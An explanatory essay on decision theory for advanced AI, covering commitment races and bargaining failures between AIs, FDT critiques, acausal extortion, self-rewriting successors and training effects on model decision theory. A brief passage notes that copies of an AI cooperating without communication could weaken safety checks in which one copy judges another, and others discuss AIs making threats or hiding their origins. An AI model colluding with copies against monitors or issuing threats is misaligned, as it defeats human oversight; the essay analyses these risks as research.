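Suppose each AI puts h, the probability that the other is stubborn, at 0.1. Each then expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from being modest, so both demand 60 and get nothing. If each had put h at 0.3, it would have expected 42 from demanding 60 and 47 from being modest, so both would have been modest and received 50. Neither pair miscalculated. The first pair got nothing because each AI underestimated how likely the other was to be stubborn, and couldn't back down once it found out.

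Accurate beliefs would make the race much less destructive. If each AI made the high demand one time in five, and both knew it, the two options would be worth the same to each of them. They would clash in 4 per cent of encounters and average 48 units each instead of 50. The heavy losses occur when AIs misjudge each other and can't correct the mistake.

Some people doubt that very intelligent agents would fight, because afterwards both could always name a deal they would have preferred. DiGiovanni replies that an agent's strategy can be the best available given what the agent knew when choosing it, and still turn out badly for everyone. Uncertainty about the other side's strength can have the same result as uncertainty about its commitments. Two sides might do well to divide a prize in proportion to each one's chance of winning a fight over it, but each may suspect the other of exaggerating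 its chances and have no way to check.

Larger demands can look even more tempting. If the high demand is d units and a modest rival accepts the rest, demanding d is the better bet whenever h is below (d − 50)/50, which is 0.8 for a demand of 90. But a rival willing to accept 40 may well refuse 10. DiGiovanni doesn't expect very aggressive demands to be the norm, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair one. But he thinks an AI with unusual values might find the gamble worthwhile, for instance because it had little to lose from a fight.

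### Two fair rules that collide

In that example, anyone who demanded 60 was asking for more than an even split. Bargaining can also break down when each party wants only what it considers fair.

Suppose A and B value the possible deals differently, so their payoffs don't always add up to 100. With A's payoff listed first, they can reach any point on or below the straight lines from (0, 100) to (60, 80) and then to (100, 0). If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

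The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two payoffs. That deal is (60, 80), where the product is 4,800. Moving along the lines in either direction lowers the product, for example to 4,200 at (70, 60).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal. Here each side could get at most 100, so their payoffs must be equal, and the best such deal is about (66.7, 66.7).

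The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both treat the parties symmetrically, and there is a good argument for each. Nash's rule gives the same result if deals that nobody was going to choose become unavailable. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a side never ends up with less because its own opportunities have improved.

A does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives it 66.7 instead of 60, while B does better under Nash's, which gives it 80 instead of 66.7. If each commits to demanding the larger amount, both get nothing, because B can have at most 66.7 if A gets 66.7. A would have given up less than 7 units by accepting B's preferred rule, and B just over 13 by accepting A's.

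In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a little while, after which each rewrites itself to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies it. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. Both commitments were meant as a defence, but they lock the AIs into all-out war when they meet many years later.

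Yudkowsky's proposal for the Ultimatum Game, to refuse unfair offers only some of the time, would soften this clash. If B insisted on 80 and offered A 60, A could refuse slightly more than one time in six. B would then expect a little less than 66.7, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than A thinks fair. This is far better than certain war, but it still leaves some chance of a breakdown, and it deters B only if B considers A's policy when choosing its demand.

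### Why sharing a theory is not enough

A common response to commitment races is that a sensible AI should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy. He says that even if everyone who wants a fair deal has the same deal in mind, the policy prevents conflict only if nearly all powerful AIs adopt it or if the other party adjusts its demand in response.

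Relying on the other party to adjust is risky. An AI that follows the Fair Policy doesn't adjust its demand to suit an aggressive rival, because doing so would let the rival exploit it. The rival may refuse to adjust for the same reason.

A follower of FDT treats its choice of policy as fixing the output of every agent that runs the same algorithm, but two AIs can both endorse FDT and run different algorithms. Each has to decide how to model the negotiation, which evidence about its rival to take seriously, and how to approximate probabilities that would take too long to calculate exactly. Its demands depend on all of these steps. If the steps differ enough, one AI's decision to ask for a fair share doesn't determine what the other will ask for, so a follower of FDT can't assume that nearly everyone would adopt the policy it chooses.

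DiGiovanni points out that the best bargaining procedure depends on who else is bargaining, so even very capable AIs may not converge on one. An AI that has mostly dealt with opponents who gave way may have learned to stand firm, while one that has dealt with stubborn opponents may have learned to compromise. Both could be highly capable and still be badly prepared for each other.

The choice of theory still makes some difference. In the race over 100 units, suppose that A thinks B has a 10 per cent chance of demanding 60 if A is modest. A causal agent uses the same 10 per cent for both of its options and demands 60. An evidential agent makes the modest demand if it would take its own high demand as evidence that B's chance of demanding 60 is above about 18 per cent. A functional agent would do the same if a shared algorithm explained the increase. So even a fairly weak resemblance between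 the two AIs could prevent conflict, provided that they recognised it and their theories took it into account.

But neither side can assume that the two reason alike, and each may have a reason to change that if they do. In a discussion below his essay, DiGiovanni notes that an agent confident of winning a concession has an incentive to make its reasoning independent of its rival's, if it can. Its high demand would then no longer be a sign that the rival would also make a high demand.

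### Updateless agents in Chicken

Since updateless agents don't need to bind themselves in advance, it is natural to hope that they could stay out of commitment races.

The difficulty appears when two updateless agents meet. Once one learns that its rival is demanding 60, it would get the most by settling for 40. But a policy of settling encourages rivals to demand 60. If the agent's prior (the probabilities it started with) implies that most rivals will give way, its best policy may be to demand 60 whatever it learns. A rival with a similar prior adopts the same policy. Neither demand depends on the other, so the agents are in effect choosing at the same moment, like the blindfolded drivers. DiGiovanni concludes that they are back in a game of Chicken. Each has a reason to go straight to the extent that it expected the other to swerve, and nothing guarantees that their expectations are compatible.

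Martín Soto makes a similar case in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a properly updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can safely learn anything, but his concern is which facts it should let affect its actions. An agent that lets its demand depend on its rival's can avoid a crash but may be exploited, while one that doesn't is safe from exploitation but may crash. Agents with different priors will weigh these risks differently, and Soto knows of no rule that works for all of them.

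Another commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent would treat the results of its own calculations as settled and be updateless only about what it observes. The agent would then never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto replied that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they calculate. Some might also have committed early, while their beliefs were still far apart.

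DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness could prevent some careless commitments. An "open-minded" updateless agent does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. If A had committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule only because it had never heard of Nash's, it could correct the oversight when it met B. Open-mindedness wouldn't change A's commitment if A had known both rules and gambled on the one that gave it more.

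Kokotajlo encountered this problem himself. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He writes in *The Commitment Races problem* that he is now glad he could not make the resolution binding.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that threats and costly fights would be rare among AIs, even though they are fairly rare in human society. A person can't make a binding lifelong commitment at will, but an AI might only have to change its code, and it may find it easier to convince others that the change is real. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are. Reputation may also restrain them less, particularly if a single threat can be devastating or if they don't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where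 no authority can stop them, and that an AI should be less likely to do so than people are.

These reasons are plausible, but they rest on guesses about what future AIs will be like, and some of them could also make cooperation easier. An AI that can make a believable threat can probably also make a believable promise to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to make commitments can both reduce and increase the risk of conflict. It also raises the concern that others may believe a commitment only if no human can cancel it. Anyone who wanted to be believed would then have a reason to hand the decision to an AI, which would make a mistaken commitment harder to undo.

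The argument also holds only if at least two parties are strong enough to hurt each other. If Cohen is right about the first superintelligence's lead, there would be only one such party on Earth.

A stronger objection is that any AI able to do great harm would foresee the danger. If a human reader can tell that two AIs shouldn't lock in rival definitions of bullying, surely a superintelligence can. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to do it well. All of them would benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each would gain by committing early. He hopes that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to hurt anyone, but he wouldn't count on it.

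*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligence faces little time pressure, because it can think for as long as it likes provided that it commits before it simulates its rivals. According to the essay, it would know that its rivals are doing the same, and so would choose a demand likely to be compatible with theirs, such as about half. It could also limit the losses from small clashes by punishing excessive demands only in proportion to the excess. In the essay's example, two sides that each claim 51 per cent of a pie end up with 47 per cent each.

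Within days, the essay's author had become less confident. The author questioned whether an AI could think carefully about what to commit to without imagining its rivals accurately enough for them to influence it, and then found what might be a fatal flaw. An AI could gain by adding an exception to its commitment, so that it gives way to any rival that committed without knowing about the exception. This seems safe, because such a rival can't have been trying to exploit the exception. But if many AIs reason this way, committing early and in ignorance becomes a winning strategy again.

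Soto questions the assumption that superintelligences will solve any problem that looks hard to us. The assumption is reasonable for a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. But beating a copy of oneself at Go doesn't get easier with improvement, because the copy improves too. Bargaining may be more like that, since smarter agents would be better both at coordinating and at finding ways to win a slightly larger share. Which of these two abilities improves faster is an open question.

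Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part, but both think the stakes are high enough to justify work on the problem. DiGiovanni is particularly concerned about early AIs, which could become powerful enough to take part in high-stakes bargaining before they are any good at it. Their developers could also build a poor bargaining policy into them without realising it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), one of the group's two research streams is now on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies.

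## The view that non-causal theories carry dangers of their own

If AIs can fail to strike a bargain whatever theory they follow, replacing CDT won't prevent such failures. Replacing it might also create problems that a causal agent doesn't have. Critics of FDT say that it can require an agent to choose a disaster it could easily avoid, and that nobody knows how to calculate what it recommends.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

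In Bomb, MacAskill's main example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box because she expected it to take the right one. If she had expected it to take the left box, she would have put no bomb there. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its behaviour again.

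Causal and evidential agents pay the $100 and live. A functional agent takes the left box and burns. It gets there by comparing two policies for what to do on seeing the bomb. Let D be the dollar value it places on its own life. The average losses are then about

Go right: $100

Go left: D / 10²⁴

Under FDT, going left has a low expected cost because the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb. Even if the agent values its life at a trillion dollars, that policy costs a trillionth of a dollar on average. FDT would recommend paying only if the agent valued its life at more than $10²⁶.

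MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a rule he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this rule, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each option will bring should take the option with the best result. The rule applies here because the agent can see the bomb.

Demski replies that the problem's description includes the chance that the predictor is right, so a fair test has to count all the agents the predictor examines. Of a trillion trillion agents disposed to go left, about one burns and the rest save $100, while nearly all of those disposed to go right pay the $100. Defenders of FDT also compare the objection to faulting somebody for not buying a lottery ticket that happened to win. MacAskill disagrees because he sees no reason to judge a choice by how the agent would have fared in worlds it knows it isn't in.

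One commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, a real agent that sees a bomb there can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and an updateless agent will then take the right-hand box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stating that the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb.

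The verdict in favor of going left requires a more accurate predictor than any real one is likely to be. If the agent values its life at $10 million, going left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 times. With an error rate of one in a thousand, going left would cost $10,000 on average, so an agent following functional decision theory would pay the $100 instead. An AI that follows the theory is therefore in more danger from overestimating a predictor's accuracy than from meeting a nearly perfect predictor.

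### Blackmail, procreation and revenge

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. FDT tells the victim to refuse, since people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because this victim is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

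He also questions whether followers of FDT really do better. In his example, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have the child. A follower of causal decision theory in the same position would not have the child and would be much happier.

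In a later case from Schwarz, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A functional agent can also take both, but it gets only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that this problem is unfair by their definition, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. That answer is of limited use to an engineer, who can't ensure that an AI meets only fair problems. Schwarz sees no way to tell, without more information about the world, whether anyone is more likely to meet this demon or the one in the ordinary problem.

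The engineer could instead leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride would rather ruin both itself and a blackmailer than pay, so blackmailers would avoid it. One that cared about other people would cooperate in many prisoner's dilemmas. Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others, and accept that it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Concern for others seems safer than pride in a powerful AI, since a proud one would sometimes want to hurt people who crossed it.

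### Supposing that a program returned something else

All these verdicts assume that one can work out what FDT recommends. To score an option it won't take, an FDT agent has to suppose that its algorithm gives an output it doesn't give. But the output of a fixed program on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so the agent is supposing something mathematically impossible, as if it supposed that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336.

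Yudkowsky and Soares leave this problem open and describe it as technical. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that it is philosophical and has no solution. The essay starts from a standard system of mathematics, such as Peano arithmetic, that can prove what any halting program returns. It uses the term "computational logical counterfactual" for supposing that a program does something it doesn't do, such as return a different output. According to jessicata, FDT needs such counterfactuals and there are none, so nobody will ever be able to state the theory adequately.

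Suppose an agent is a program that chooses $10 over $5. Arithmetic proves that its output is "$10". If we also assume that its output is "$5", we get a contradiction, from which every statement follows in ordinary logic. We can then prove both that taking $5 would make the agent a millionaire and that it would leave the agent with nothing. Schwarz made the same complaint in 2018, remarking that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would contain a round square.

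In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), jessicata suggested ways to do without such suppositions. One is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will do can still ask what follows if it takes each option. But if it becomes certain too early that it will take $5, then "if I take $10, something terrible happens" becomes true simply because its first half is false, and the agent may take the $5 for that reason.

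The other suggestion is that an agent which had acted differently would have had different source code. This removes the contradiction, but Demski objects that it could cause the agent to make bad choices. For example, an agent might have learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world in which its source code is different. That world may differ in other ways too, and going right might yield 100 there. The agent might then go right in the real world and get 5. jessicata replied that it is stranger still to imagine a program that always picks the best option picking a worse one.

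In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek, a philosopher who favours CDT, is more optimistic about FDT on this point. Kocurek notes that most people don't know what algorithm they use, so they can suppose that "my algorithm, whatever it is, says one box" without supposing anything impossible. The impossible supposition arises only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs and holds that fixed. Few people are in that position, but an AI that has read its own code could be. Even then, Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved, because logicians have several accounts of how to reason from impossible assumptions. An AI might also learn by trial and error which assumed dependencies lead to good results.

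Attempts to define a version of FDT that avoids the difficulty include *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026). Any such version still has to determine which other systems count as running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill doubts that there is always an answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different things if they use it as we do. How the machines work physically doesn't determine which meaning is correct. Demski answers that other theories have similar trouble with agents that can prove facts about their own code, and that FDT at least addresses it.

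An AI that follows functional decision theory could lose money by misjudging which agents are copies of it. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma with a $1,000,000 reward for mutual cooperation. If it mistakes an unrelated defector for a copy and cooperates, it gets nothing, when it could have had $1,000 by defecting. If it mistakes a copy for a stranger and defects, it gets $1,000, when it could have had $1,000,000. With these payoffs, the second mistake is far more expensive. But a swindler who could pass as a copy would make $1,001,000 from each AI they fooled, so an AI that follows functional decision theory would attract impostors that one following causal decision theory would not.

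### Decisions that rest on an early prior

Another weakness of updateless agents is that they judge every policy by the probabilities they started with, which may be poor. This weakness doesn't depend on impossible suppositions. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that it may well make such agents do worse on average.

Suppose an updateless AI is deciding in advance how to treat extorters with a long record of carrying out their threats. As in the earlier model, each demands 10 and threatens a harm of 100. Some extorters are undeterrable and would build such a record whatever the AI did. Others are calculating and would build one only if they expected the AI to pay on seeing it. The AI assigns a prior probability of 1 per cent to the undeterrable kind and 99 per cent to the calculating kind.

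If its policy is to pay, it loses 10 either way. If its policy is to refuse, it loses 100 to an extorter who can't be deterred and nothing to a calculating one, who leaves it alone. Refusing loses 1 on average, so it adopts that policy.

Now the AI meets an extorter with a long record. A calculating extorter would not have threatened an AI whose policy is to refuse, so this one must be undeterrable. The AI can work out that it will lose 100 by refusing and would lose 10 by paying, but it refuses anyway. If half of all extorters are in fact undeterrable, its policy loses 50 on average, whereas paying would lose 10. Further encounters won't change its mind as long as its prior allows that a calculating extorter might have staged each one.

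The AI has made no mistake by its own prior, and Soto grants that an agent whose only aim is to do well by its prior should be updateless. He objects that any real agent's prior leaves out a great deal, particularly about other agents, who may be as complicated as it is. At some point the agent has to stop refining its prior and act on it, and he thinks that point comes long before it knows enough to bind itself permanently. A commenter answered that an updateless agent can always adopt the policy of learning as an ordinary agent does, if that policy looks best. But the early prior determines whether it looks best, and in the example the AI considered paying in response to the evidence and rejected that policy.

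Updateless agents also risk crashing into one another in the game of Chicken, for much the same reason. The danger is greatest for an AI that becomes updateless while it still knows little about the world.

### Threats from parties the agent can only reason about

In an acausal threat, unlike ordinary extortion, no message passes between the two sides. The victim reasons that some distant party might exist, perhaps a superintelligence too far away for any signal to arrive. This party might be able to predict the victim, want something from it, and plan to do something terrible unless the victim complies. The party would make such a plan only if it expected the victim to think of the plan and obey.

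A causal agent ignores such a threat. If the agent would lose 10 units of utility by obeying, and obeying cannot affect what the distant party does, then the agent counts obeying as 10 units worse than not obeying, however large the threatened harm and however likely the party is to exist. A party that could predict this would gain nothing by making the threat.

An evidential agent can't dismiss the threat so quickly, because its own obedience might be evidence that the harm won't happen. If the harm is a billion times worse than obeying, the agent will obey as soon as it thinks the probability of harm is more than one in a billion lower if it obeys. Almost any speculation could produce a difference that small. A functional agent can defend itself better by refusing all such threats as a matter of policy, though refusal has the same limits here as against ordinary extorters.

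The Singularity Institute's researchers wanted to replace CDT partly because they feared such threats, but CDT is the theory least vulnerable to them. A CDT agent might still obey if it suspected that it was a simulation run by the extorter, because it would then believe that its choice could lead directly to punishment.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans and that dwelling on it is at best a waste of time. This argument may not apply to an AI, which might be able to model a distant mind in much more detail than a person can.

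### Copies that cooperate and copies that fight

FDT's ability to coordinate without contact is usually counted as an advantage. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 copies of an agent that can't communicate with each other or choose at random. Each has a different serial number and cares only about its own winnings. Any copy can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, every copy that didn't volunteer receives $1 million.

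Copies that follow causal or evidential decision theory all decline to volunteer, so nobody gets anything. Copies that use FDT to choose a policy all work out the same plan, such as "number 1 volunteers and the rest don't". Number 1 then loses a dollar and the other 999 become millionaires. There are 1,000 equally good plans, so the copies succeed only if they all break the tie in the same way. A copy that already knew it was number 1 would not want to start following FDT.

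Not every version of FDT achieves this, either. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* shows that an agent that expects to be copied and then given a role would rather be updateless than follow the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, though the version they prefer may avoid the problem.

If copies of an AI can cooperate without communicating, they could weaken safety checks that rely on one copy judging another. MacDermott and colleagues also raise this risk.

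On the other hand, copies that reason causally may be more likely to fight each other. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each go to prison for five years because both confess. If both had stayed silent, each would have served one year. Copies of an AI could similarly waste resources by competing for computing power or money.

How far causal copies would fight depends on what they want. Schwarz's prisoners confess because neither cares about the other's sentence. If each minded both sentences equally, neither could do worse by staying silent, and two causal agents would have no reason to confess. Copies with a shared goal would be in the same position, so the argument that causal copies would fight applies mainly to copies with separate interests. Developers have some influence over both the interests and the reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory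 more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that training on dilemmas of this kind can shift a model towards CDT.

### When a causal agent might be enough

Yudkowsky himself doesn't think the first very capable AI has to follow FDT or one of its relatives. In a 2018 discussion, he said it should have the limited task of keeping the world from being destroyed by a dangerous AI that somebody else might build three months later. He thought developers could plausibly use a causal agent for this.

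He wanted to limit what such an agent thinks about, its capability and its ability to rewrite itself, and these limits would also keep it from dwelling on distant extorters. He still considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, such as an AI that works out what humanity would want on reflection and then brings it about, but he advised against attempting those first anyway.

Even for the limited system, Yudkowsky wanted the designers to understand the theories they chose not to use, so they would know which kinds of thinking to rule out. He compared them to programmers choosing between two ways to sort a list, mergesort and the more complicated quicksort. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but picked mergesort because it was easier to debug, much more than one who picked mergesort because it was the best method they could understand.

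## Whether an AI would repair its own decision theory

Faults in a decision theory would matter much less if any AI capable of serious damage would notice and fix them. The Singularity Institute itself expected the first self-improving AI to start with many flawed components, which the AI would examine and replace on its way to superintelligence. If the institute's researchers could see that CDT leaves an agent open to extortion, a cleverer AI could presumably see it too.

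An AI wouldn't have to repair its decision theory immediately. An AI that will fix a weakness within a century comes to no harm if nobody exploits the weakness before then. Building such an AI should be easier than building one with no flaws from the start.

Soares and Fallenstein raise an objection to their own research programme. They grant that CDT's faults wouldn't matter if a CDT agent, free to adopt any decision procedure, would choose a good one, so they ask which procedure it would choose.

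### What a causal agent would turn itself into

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has some reason to change, because it would bind itself to one-boxing if it could do so before the prediction. In Schwarz's usage, binding turns one's future self into an automaton that no longer makes the decision. An AI that could rewrite its code could do this for all its later dealings with predictors. Logical decision theorists call the program it would write Son-of-CDT.

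Suppose an AI that follows causal decision theory rewrites itself on Tuesday. On Friday it will face Newcomb's problem twice, once against each of two predictors who never err, with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. The first predictor copied the AI's code on Monday and worked out from it how the AI would rewrite itself and what the new version would choose. The second will make his forecast on Wednesday from a copy of the new code.

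On Tuesday the AI considers what each possible rewrite would cause. The Monday predictor has already made her forecast and the AI can't change it, so, as in the ordinary problem, taking both of her boxes looks $1,000 better whatever she predicted. The Wednesday predictor hasn't made his forecast yet, so the rewrite will affect it. Against him, a successor that takes one box gets $1,000,000 and a successor that takes both gets $1,000. The AI therefore writes a successor that takes both boxes from the Monday predictor but only one from the Wednesday predictor.

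| Agent | From the Monday predictor | From the Wednesday predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT without a rewrite | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Son-of-CDT does far better than its parent, but it still ends up with $999,000 less than an agent using functional decision theory would. Soares and Fallenstein's general rule is that the successor will always do what would have looked best according to the causal picture its parent had at a time t, which here is Tuesday.

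If a causal AI turns itself into a functional agent on Tuesday, the change does nothing to fill the Monday predictor's box. By the causal AI's reckoning, a functional successor would just leave $1,000 behind. A participant in one online discussion had argued that a causal AI that wants only to make paperclips should prefer a functional successor, which would win the money from both predictors and could use it to make more paperclips. The participant later realised that they had been assuming the Monday predictor would examine the new program and update her forecast.

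The dates are shorthand for what the rewrite can physically influence. If the Monday predictor looked at the AI again on Wednesday and revised her forecast, Son-of-CDT would take one box from her too. If someone forecast the AI's behaviour on Thursday using only Monday's copy, without learning of the rewrite, Son-of-CDT would take both boxes.

The same limit applies to copies. Suppose two copies of an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) are about to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each may rewrite itself first. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends no rewrite, because neither copy's change would cause the other to change, so both defect. If the original had rewritten itself before being copied, the copies would have inherited the new program and cooperated.

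The harm from this leftover flaw would depend on who holds old copies. An AI that rewrote itself in its first hour might leave almost nobody able to exploit the flaw. One participant in another discussion suggested that an AI that started with CDT might be safer, because its successor wouldn't try to influence events from before it existed and would be ready before it met any rival. However, developers tend to store earlier versions of their models, and a thief may have taken one. Either would have the equivalent of Monday's copy for as long as they kept the file. The researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail could use such a copy to predict correctly that the successor would pay him.

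A causal agent might avoid some of these losses without changing its decision theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers whether such an agent could follow the policy that looked best beforehand by changing its beliefs about where it is. As in Neal's argument about simulated participants, the agent could then take just one box from the Monday predictor, but only if she makes her forecast by running something that the AI might mistake for itself.

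### Whether the successor would still be open to exploitation

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Michael Cohen asked Yudkowsky why an AI that follows causal decision theory and has no rivals couldn't replace itself with an unexploitable one before a dangerous adversary appeared. Yudkowsky answered that the successor would inherit the weakness. He gave the example of the Ultimatum Game, in which an agent that follows logical decision theory refuses any offer below $9.99 out of $10 from a causal agent.

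His argument treats building a successor as another round of the same game. Suppose the causal AI can build either a firm successor, which never offers more than $5, or a yielding one, which offers whatever the logical agent insists on. It expects the logical agent to hold out for $9.99 from whichever it builds. The firm successor would get nothing and the yielding one would get a cent, so the AI builds the yielding one. The logical agent can work this out in advance, so it has a reason to hold out against anything a causal agent builds. The causal AI sees the logical agent's policy as beyond its control, just as it did when it made the offer itself.

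Cohen questioned what would count as a successor. He argued that it can't mean every agent that comes to exist after a causal agent, because some human has surely reasoned causally already, and logical agents would then have to treat everyone as a successor. He asked whether a logical AI would be offered only one cent if its human creator had a causal ancestor. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that causal agents would tend to converge on, and that it is as well defined as CDT and as easy to exploit. Cohen still thought Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, since a causal AI would build whatever it expected to do best against its likely adversaries. If logical agents dealt fairly with some kind of new agent, the causal AI would build that kind.

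Cohen's argument works if logical agents judge a newcomer only by how it will behave, whereas Yudkowsky's requires them to consider how it came to have its code. Another participant, Linda Linsefors, asked how they would know this. She suggested that a successor could hide its history, or at least leave others unsure of it, and could then escape exploitation if its code were changed in the right ways.

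A successor wouldn't have to conceal its origin perfectly. Suppose the logical agent gives probability c to the newcomer's being a yielding successor, and otherwise expects a firm agent that will offer $5 and no more. Insisting on $9.99 earns the logical agent $9.99 × c on average, while insisting on $5 earns it $5 from either kind. Insisting on $9.99 is better only if c is above about one half, so a successor that could bring c slightly below that would be offered an even split. Hiding would be much harder from a rival with Monday's copy, because the rival could read the plan to hide in the code.

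Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest when the AI faces parties who modelled it before the rewrite. For parties who meet only the successor, the argument holds only if they trace its origins and keep to their policy whatever they find. If the AI had misjudged them and built a successor that would not give in, they too would get nothing.

### Whether losses would force a repair

An AI that never thought about decision theory might still change if its mistakes kept costing it money, or if its developers noticed the losses. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a well-known argument of this kind. On this argument, an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent system wouldn't accept such trades. The conclusion is that advanced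 AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

Bales thinks the argument fails. The standard proof that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser relies on four conditions, and nobody has shown that violating one of them, continuity, leads to a guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to give up a guaranteed B for a gamble between A and C if the risk of C is small enough. An agent that refuses every such gamble may pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same to remove a 0.01 per cent risk. The agent may get what it paid for, even though the payment looks foolish. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it.

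He sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT as largely separate. Both theories maximise expected utility but interpret "if" differently, so pressure to maximise expected utility wouldn't favour either. But his distinction between guaranteed losses and other drawbacks is useful here, because few of the losses that worry critics of CDT are guaranteed.

The two-box sale with its opt-out fee is an exception, because a developer who saw an AI pay $0.20 to avoid an offer it could have declined for free would know that something was wrong. But a causal AI that accepts one cent in the Ultimatum Game ends up a cent richer than if it had refused, and one that pays an extorter 10 to avoid a harm of 100 ends up 90 better off. Both choices look sensible, and the loss shows up only in a comparison with a different kind of agent, one that would have received a better offer or no threat. To see it, developers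 would have to run both kinds of agent against opponents who could tell them apart.

Training can make the problem worse. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a training method that scores each of a model's answers by how well it would do against the model's other answers. A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. If 90 per cent of the answers cooperate, a cooperative answer scores 0.8 on average and a defecting answer scores 1.8. The training reinforces answers that score above the group's average, so defection spreads. Once every answer defects, they all score zero, even though no outsider has exploited the model.

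The same research note cites a proof by Bell and colleagues (2021) about agents that learn the value of each action from experience. When rewards depend on the agent's general policy as well as on the action it takes, such agents can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT, provided they explore enough. A developer therefore can't assume that experience will remove CDT, though the proof doesn't show that every kind of training favours it.

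### Whether reflection leads to one theory

An AI might instead correct itself by reasoning about its decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test, but Son-of-CDT, the theory a CDT agent would adopt to replace it, seems to pass, since it already makes every later choice the way the CDT agent wanted. In 2018 Yudkowsky remarked that several decision theories are stable in this way. He concluded that self-improvement wouldn't necessarily give an AI the theory its designers wanted, just as it wouldn't necessarily give it their values.

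A participant in a later online discussion took the comparison with values further, arguing that decision theories are probably more like values than like beliefs about the world, and that there is no reason to expect intelligent beings to converge on one. The participant's evidence was that causal and evidential agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agent. In the Monday predictor case, for example, an evidential AI choosing a successor on Tuesday takes its own choice as a sign of what she foresaw. It builds a successor that will take one box from her, because building it is evidence that her box is full. The causal AI builds one that takes both boxes. Neither successor would then see a reason to copy the other.

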